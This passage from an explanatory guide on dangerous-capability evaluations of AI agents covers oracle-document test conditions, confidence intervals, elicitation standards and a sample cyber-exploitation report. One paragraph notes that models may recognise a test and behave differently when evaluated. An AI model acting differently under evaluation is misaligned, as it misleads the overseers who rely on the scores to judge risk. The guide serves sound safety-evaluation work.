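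The most direct test is to run the model with several search tools, including the best available, on a large, realistic document collection. If *q* rises from 0.4 to 0.7 with tools that anyone can download, a threshold at 0.75 offers little protection. If *q* stays near 0.4 with every tool, and the actor has no other source of documents, an estimate closer to the search score is reasonable for a model that the provider can still withdraw. For open weights, better search tools may be built after release, so the ceiling is the safer choice unless the actor has no realistic way of getting the missing documents.

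## Reporting the ceiling

Most people who rely on an oracle score know the evaluation only from a system card or a briefing, often from a single sentence. If that sentence is "The model solved 60% of tasks when given the relevant documents," they can't tell whether the documents were textbooks or worked solutions, or whether the model had one attempt or ten.

### What the report has to state

A complete report answers nine questions:

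1. What harm are the evaluators worried about, who might cause it, and what does that person already have?
2. What kinds of gold documents did the model get, how many of each, and what was the cut-off date?
3. Who checked that the documents were sufficient, how did they check, and how many tasks did they drop?
4. How did the documents reach the model: in the prompt, through the search tool or in some other way?
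5. Which model version and scaffold did the evaluators test, and which company ran the model?
6. How many attempts did the agent get at each task, and what were the limits on tokens and time?
7. How many runs in each condition ended in a refusal, an unfinished answer or a technical failure, and how did those runs count?
8. What was the score in every condition, including any control runs?
9. How many tasks did the agent solve with both search and the gold documents, with only one of them, and with neither?

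The same model can perform differently depending on which company runs it. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, advises evaluators to record the provider because providers differ in how much text they let a model read and how precisely they store its parameters. A lower text limit could cut off some of the gold documents without anyone noticing.

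Refusals need an explicit scoring rule. In the joint exercise's tests on fraud and leaks of private information, Seah and colleagues counted the refusal of a harmful request as a pass, because they were measuring how safely the agents behaved. In a capability evaluation, the same refusal would be a failure. Seah and colleagues also gave a separate label to runs they couldn't judge because of a technical fault, which could be used in an oracle report too.

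Testing a version without refusals doesn't entirely remove the problem. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, notes that an OpenAI model scored higher on two such tests with its safeguards than without them. The training that removes refusals may also make a model slightly worse at the tasks. Evaluators should therefore report which version produced each score, and give both scores if they have them.

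Excluding unfinished runs can inflate a score substantially. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find and operate specialised scientific models. On a task about the structure of RNA, the runs that finished closed 85% of the gap between the language model alone and the specialised model. But only 62% of runs finished before the time limit, and counting the others as zero would lower the figure to about 53%. A report should therefore give the number of runs started as well as the number scored.

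For hazardous subjects, the report can describe the gold documents by category and leave out their titles. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving the withheld details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and including a statement from that body in the report.

### How certain the numbers are

In the 50-task example, the agent solved 30 tasks with the gold documents. On another 50 similar tasks, it might have solved 27 or 34. A confidence interval shows how far the score could plausibly be from the agent's success rate on the wider pool of such tasks.

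| Condition | Tasks solved | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 10 | 20% | 11–33% |
| Search | 18 | 36% | 24–50% |
| Oracle | 30 | 60% | 46–72% |
| Combined ceiling | 33 | 66% | 52–78% |

These are Wilson intervals, which work well for small samples. If the measured score is *m* on *n* tasks, the interval contains every true success rate *p* for which:

|m − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

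The right side is the largest difference that chance would usually produce if the true rate were *p*. For 50 tasks and a true rate of 50%, it is about 14 points, so a measured score of 60%, which is 10 points away, is within that range. For a true rate of 40%, it is also about 14 points, but 60% is 20 points away. The interval for a measured score of 60% therefore includes 50% and excludes 40%.

The combined ceiling covers two attempts, so its interval isn't comparable with the others.

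The search and oracle runs used the same tasks, so a paired test can detect a difference between them even though their intervals overlap between 46% and 50%. McNemar's exact test uses only the tasks on which the runs disagreed. The agent solved 15 tasks only with the gold documents and 3 only with search. If the two conditions were equally good, each of these 18 tasks would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. Of the 262,144 possible outcomes, 1,976 are at least as uneven as 15 to 3 (988 in each direction), so the probability of such a split is about 0.008.

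The oracle run's lead is therefore unlikely to be due to luck, but its size is much less certain. The observed gap is 24 points, and a standard approximation gives a range of 9 to 39. The small p-value also doesn't show that the oracle score is an upper bound, and the evaluators still have to explain the 3 tasks that only the search run solved.

Suppose the agent had solved none of the 50 tasks with the gold documents. Its true success rate could still be about 6%, the one-sided 95% upper limit, because an agent with that rate has about a 5% chance of failing all 50. To lower the limit to 1%, the agent would have to fail about 300 tasks in a row. Repeating the same 50 tasks wouldn't help much, because the agent might be able to solve similar tasks that the evaluators didn't include.

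Repeated attempts are still useful for measuring how much luck affects each run. Wiedmann and colleagues ran every configuration five times. Among the runs that made a genuine attempt, about 54% of the variation in scores was between repeats of the same configuration. Evaluators with repeated runs can use a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates the difficulty of each task and separates the sources of variation. In its report NIST AI 800-3, CAISI applied this method to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that it often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

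The intervals are valid only if the evaluators didn't use the same 50 tasks to improve the prompts or the scaffold. The International Network suggests setting aside 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and reporting results on the other 20–30%. That split would leave at most 15 of the 50 tasks for reporting, and a score of 9 out of 15 has an interval of 36–80%. The Network notes that the absolute number of tasks usually matters more than the percentages, so evaluators with a small set would do better to write additional tasks for tuning.

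If the evaluators improve the gold documents after seeing which tasks the agent failed, they should rerun all 50 tasks and report the scores before and after the change. Rerunning only the failed tasks would give the agent a second attempt at just those tasks where luck could raise its score.

None of these calculations accounts for errors from a badly chosen gold set. Suppose the documents for 10 of the 20 failed tasks left out a fact that another public page contained. With that page, the agent might have solved all 10 and scored 80%, well above the 46–72% interval. Only the sufficiency check can guard against this error, so the report should describe it next to the interval.

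### Wording the result

A fair statement of the result names the conditions in the same sentence as the score:

The agent solved 30 of 50 tasks (60%, 95% interval 46–72%) with relevant public documents in its prompt and one attempt per task. It solved 18 (36%) when it had to find documents itself. The 60% is an estimate of what this model and scaffold could do with better search. Better documents, more attempts or a better scaffold could raise the score.

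The table shows how small changes in wording can turn the same result into an overclaim.

| Overclaim | Why the result doesn't support it | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| "The model cannot exceed 60%." | The agent solved 66% across two conditions, and other changes could raise the score further. | "The agent solved 60% of the tasks with these documents and this scaffold." |
| "Attackers using this model will succeed 60% of the time." | Attackers may lack the documents, and their targets may differ from the test tasks. | "We would plan for 60% on similar tasks if an attacker already has the documents and makes one attempt." |
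| "The other 40% of tasks are beyond the model." | The agent may have failed because of the prompt, the budget or bad luck. | "The agent failed 20 tasks in one attempt each, and the logs suggest the following causes." |
| "The model makes people 60% more capable." | Nobody measured what people could do with the same documents. | "The evaluation did not measure uplift." |

The word "ceiling" needs a qualifier. "Retrieval ceiling" is more accurate than "capability ceiling", which suggests that the evaluators removed every obstacle when they removed only one.

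### Writing up a low score

Suppose the agent solves only 2 of the 50 tasks with the gold documents, or 4% (interval 1–13%). This is stronger evidence of inability than a 4% score with search, because the agent didn't have to find the documents. McCaslin and colleagues likewise say that evaluators may treat a poor result on a very easy test of a skill as a clear sign of weakness. They also want evaluators to report which scores would rule a capability out and whether they set those scores before the test.

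The argument works only if the evaluators tried seriously to help the agent succeed. METR's 2024 elicitation guidelines divide failures into spurious ones, which a small fix would remove, and real ones, which have no obvious fix. Refusals and bugs that cut off the instructions are spurious, while misunderstanding a difficult technical concept is a real failure. A middle group consists of trade-offs, where a fix for one task may cause problems on another. METR advises either fixing every spurious failure, even in the final test, or counting the run as a success.

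METR counts a failure caused by a missing fact as spurious if one line in every prompt could supply the fact, as with the current date. If the fact matters only to a particular task, METR counts the failure as real and keeps it in the score. An evaluation that follows METR's guidelines without providing gold documents can therefore report a low score for an agent that lacked only the right page. The oracle run also removes these task-specific failures, so most of the remaining failures should come from the model, the scaffold or the budget.

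To support a claim of inability, evaluators should read every failed run and explain what went wrong. METR also asks them to declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically, and suggests having another team try to improve it. METR calls its guidelines informed guesses that it hasn't tested experimentally, but a second team's failure to improve the score would still be useful evidence.

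The logs may also contain evidence that the agent recognised the test. The International Network warns that models may behave differently when something in the prompt suggests an evaluation, and a prompt containing exactly the right documents could easily do so. Evaluators should report any run in which the agent mentioned being tested, though an agent may notice the test without mentioning it.

Barnett and Thiergart would reject the claim even after all this work, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation has brought out everything a model can do. Their argument is weaker for misuse by people than for AI systems that act on their own. For misuse, evaluators only have to be better than the attackers at bringing out dangerous abilities. Barnett and Thiergart think that this is probably achievable against amateurs but may not be against states. The report should therefore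 limit any claim of inability to a named kind of actor:

> The agent solved 2 of 50 tasks with the documents supplied. Two teams spent six weeks trying to improve its performance on separate tasks and found no substantial gain. We conclude that the model is unlikely to complete such tasks for an amateur who cannot retrain it. We draw no conclusion about well-funded groups.

### Writing up a high score

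If the agent solves 45 of the 50 tasks, it can do this kind of work once it has the documents. The result doesn't show how often the agent would find them, or whether a person with the same documents would need the agent. The report should say that both questions are open and that the evaluators need two more tests to answer them.

The first is a realistic search test, with the best available tools and a large document collection, and the second is a comparison with people. McCaslin and colleagues ask evaluators to report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and the time and resources they had. Resources matter most in an oracle comparison, because comparing an agent that received the gold documents with people who had to search for them would make the model look more useful than it is.

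A high score may justify temporary restrictions before these tests are finished, especially if the developer plans to release the weights. The report should present these restrictions as a precaution, because the evaluators haven't yet shown that the model increases the risk.

### What existing guidance asks for

STREAM is the most detailed of the reporting standards. McCaslin and colleagues wrote its 28 criteria after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and other organisations. A report must state how the evaluators prompted the model, whether it had tools such as web search, and what scaffolding they used. For full credit, it must also give the limits on tokens or time and the sampling settings. A report must also include a confidence interval or similar measure of uncertainty and, for full credit, the number of runs.

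None of the 28 criteria mentions an oracle condition, but one is for evaluators to report results under important variations in the test, such as different access to tools, or to state that they didn't try any. McCaslin and colleagues note that such results can give clues to the upper and lower bounds of performance, so an oracle score belongs under this criterion, next to the search score.

However, a developer can get full credit on this criterion by explaining why it tested no variations. STREAM measures only how clearly a report describes an evaluation, so even a badly flawed evaluation can meet the standard. A report that gives only a search score could satisfy every criterion and still lead readers to underestimate the risk.

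In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced NIST AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary US guidance written by CAISI. The International Network refers evaluators to the draft for advice on designing scaffolds and isolating agents from other systems. CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

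In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton researchers discuss the draft's reporting practices. The draft asks evaluators to analyze uncertainty statistically and qualify their claims suitably. It also tells them to consider publishing results for individual items, which would let readers work out the overlap between conditions. None of the practices the researchers quote mentions an oracle condition. They want NIST to go further on repeated runs and make them a basic requirement, because an agent that always fails the same tasks can have the same average as one that fails different tasks each time.

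Seah and colleagues say the joint exercise was mainly about methods, not the models' scores. None of the variations in its cyber tests was an oracle run. The International Network's later guidance calls for standard errors or intervals and covers prompts, reasoning effort, providers and safeguards. It doesn't treat the supply of documents as a setting to vary, and it leaves agent evaluations and the interpretation of results to other publications.

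The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has broader requirements. According to the International Network, signatories must minimise under-elicitation and show that their evaluations have internal validity (the result has the cause the evaluators claim), external validity (the result carries over to the real world) and reproducibility. These requirements don't mention an oracle condition either. An oracle run can improve internal validity by separating search failures from other failures, but it may reduce external validity because real users don't receive a perfect set of documents. A developer that follows the code should therefore also report a score from realistic search.

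### When a ceiling expires

An oracle score applies to one model, one scaffold and one set of documents, so changing any of them can make the score out of date.

A new model needs new runs in every condition. In the main experiments by Wiedmann and colleagues, which used three Qwen models, extra information about the task affected the results more than the model's size or the time it had. When they repeated the experiments with Claude Sonnet 5, extra time had the largest effect. A retrieval gap measured on one model could therefore be badly wrong for the next. A model that has had further training also counts as new, even if the developer keeps its name.

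A new scaffold can raise the oracle score as well as the search score, for example by helping the agent test its work or keep track of long documents. Instead of repeating the full evaluation for every new scaffold, evaluators can start by rerunning the tasks that the agent failed even with the gold documents. A second attempt will solve some of these by luck, so evaluators should also rerun the old scaffold on them. If the new scaffold solves clearly more, they should repeat the full evaluation.

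New public documents can change what a fair gold set contains. After a zero-day vulnerability is disclosed, attackers who had only general references can read a description of the specific target. If a working attack is published later, those attackers may also have a worked solution. In biology, a new paper or training video could fill a gap that had made the tasks difficult. The evaluators should name a person to watch for such publications, because the developer may not notice a change unrelated to its model.

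A ceiling can also become too pessimistic. If almost everyone has patched the vulnerabilities used in a test, the agent may still score 60% but have few real systems left to attack.

Because evaluators can't foresee every change, the report should also include a review date. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to predict how much performance might improve over the next three to six months as tools and elicitation get better, or over 12 to 24 months for a model with open weights. Those periods are reasonable starting points for setting the date. At the review, evaluators should compare their earlier prediction with what agents can do by then, which would show whether their safety margins tend to be too small.

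### A sample report

The main scores in this sample come from the 50-task example. The other details are fictional.

#### Oracle retrieval evaluation of Model A, 15 September 2026

With public advisories and guides in its prompt, the agent exploited the target flaw in 30 of 50 test applications (60%). It succeeded in 18 (36%) when it had to find the documents itself. Before testing, the evaluators and the developer agreed that a score of 50% would call for stronger safeguards. The 60% oracle score is above that threshold, but its interval extends down to 46%. The 36% search score is below it, with an interval that ends just under 50%.

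| Item | Details |
|---|---|
| Threat and actor | A person with basic computing skills attacks small organisations that haven't patched publicly known flaws. The person can read public advisories but can't retrain the model. |
| Gold documents | 50 advisories and 62 topic guides, all public by 1 June 2026. The set contains no patches or worked solutions. A government institute inspected it, and this report withholds the titles. |
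| Sufficiency | Two security specialists completed every task using only these documents. They dropped 6 of the original 56 tasks because they couldn't find adequate documents. |
| Delivery | The agent received the documents in its prompt and kept its search tool. In the search run, it used a frozen collection of 120,000 documents that included the gold set. |
| Model and scaffold | Model A, version of 3 August 2026, on the developer's servers, with a command line. The evaluators tuned the prompts on 20 other tasks. |
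| Attempts and budget | One attempt per task in each condition, with limits of 3 million tokens and two hours. The supplied documents didn't count towards the token limit. |
| Refusals and faults | The developer supplied a version without refusal training. The agent refused one task in the oracle run, which counts as a failure. The evaluators found no technical faults. |

| Condition | Solved | Score | 95% interval |
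|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 10 of 50 | 20% | 11–33% |
| Search | 18 of 50 | 36% | 24–50% |
| Search, with irrelevant text in the prompt | 19 of 50 | 38% | 26–52% |
| Oracle | 30 of 50 | 60% | 46–72% |
| Solved with search, oracle or both | 33 of 50 | 66% | 52–78% |

The agent solved 15 tasks in both the search and oracle runs, 15 only with the gold documents, and 3 only with search, and it failed 17 in both. The difference between the two runs is unlikely to be due to chance (exact McNemar test, p = 0.008). Across both runs, the agent solved 33 of the 50 tasks (66%). In a second oracle run, it solved 3 tasks that it had failed in the first, so two oracle attempts also reach 66%, and luck may explain the 3 tasks it solved only with search.

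The evaluators recommend planning for a 66% success rate when an attacker already has the right advisory and can make two attempts. For an attacker who starts with only a target, they recommend testing again with stronger search tools before the developer relaxes any safeguards. The intervals account for the limited number of tasks but not for errors in choosing documents. The evaluation did not test people, so it does not measure uplift.

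These results expire on 15 March 2027. The evaluators will review them sooner if the developer changes the model, a better scaffold becomes available, or someone publishes a patch analysis or working attack for any of the 50 flaws.
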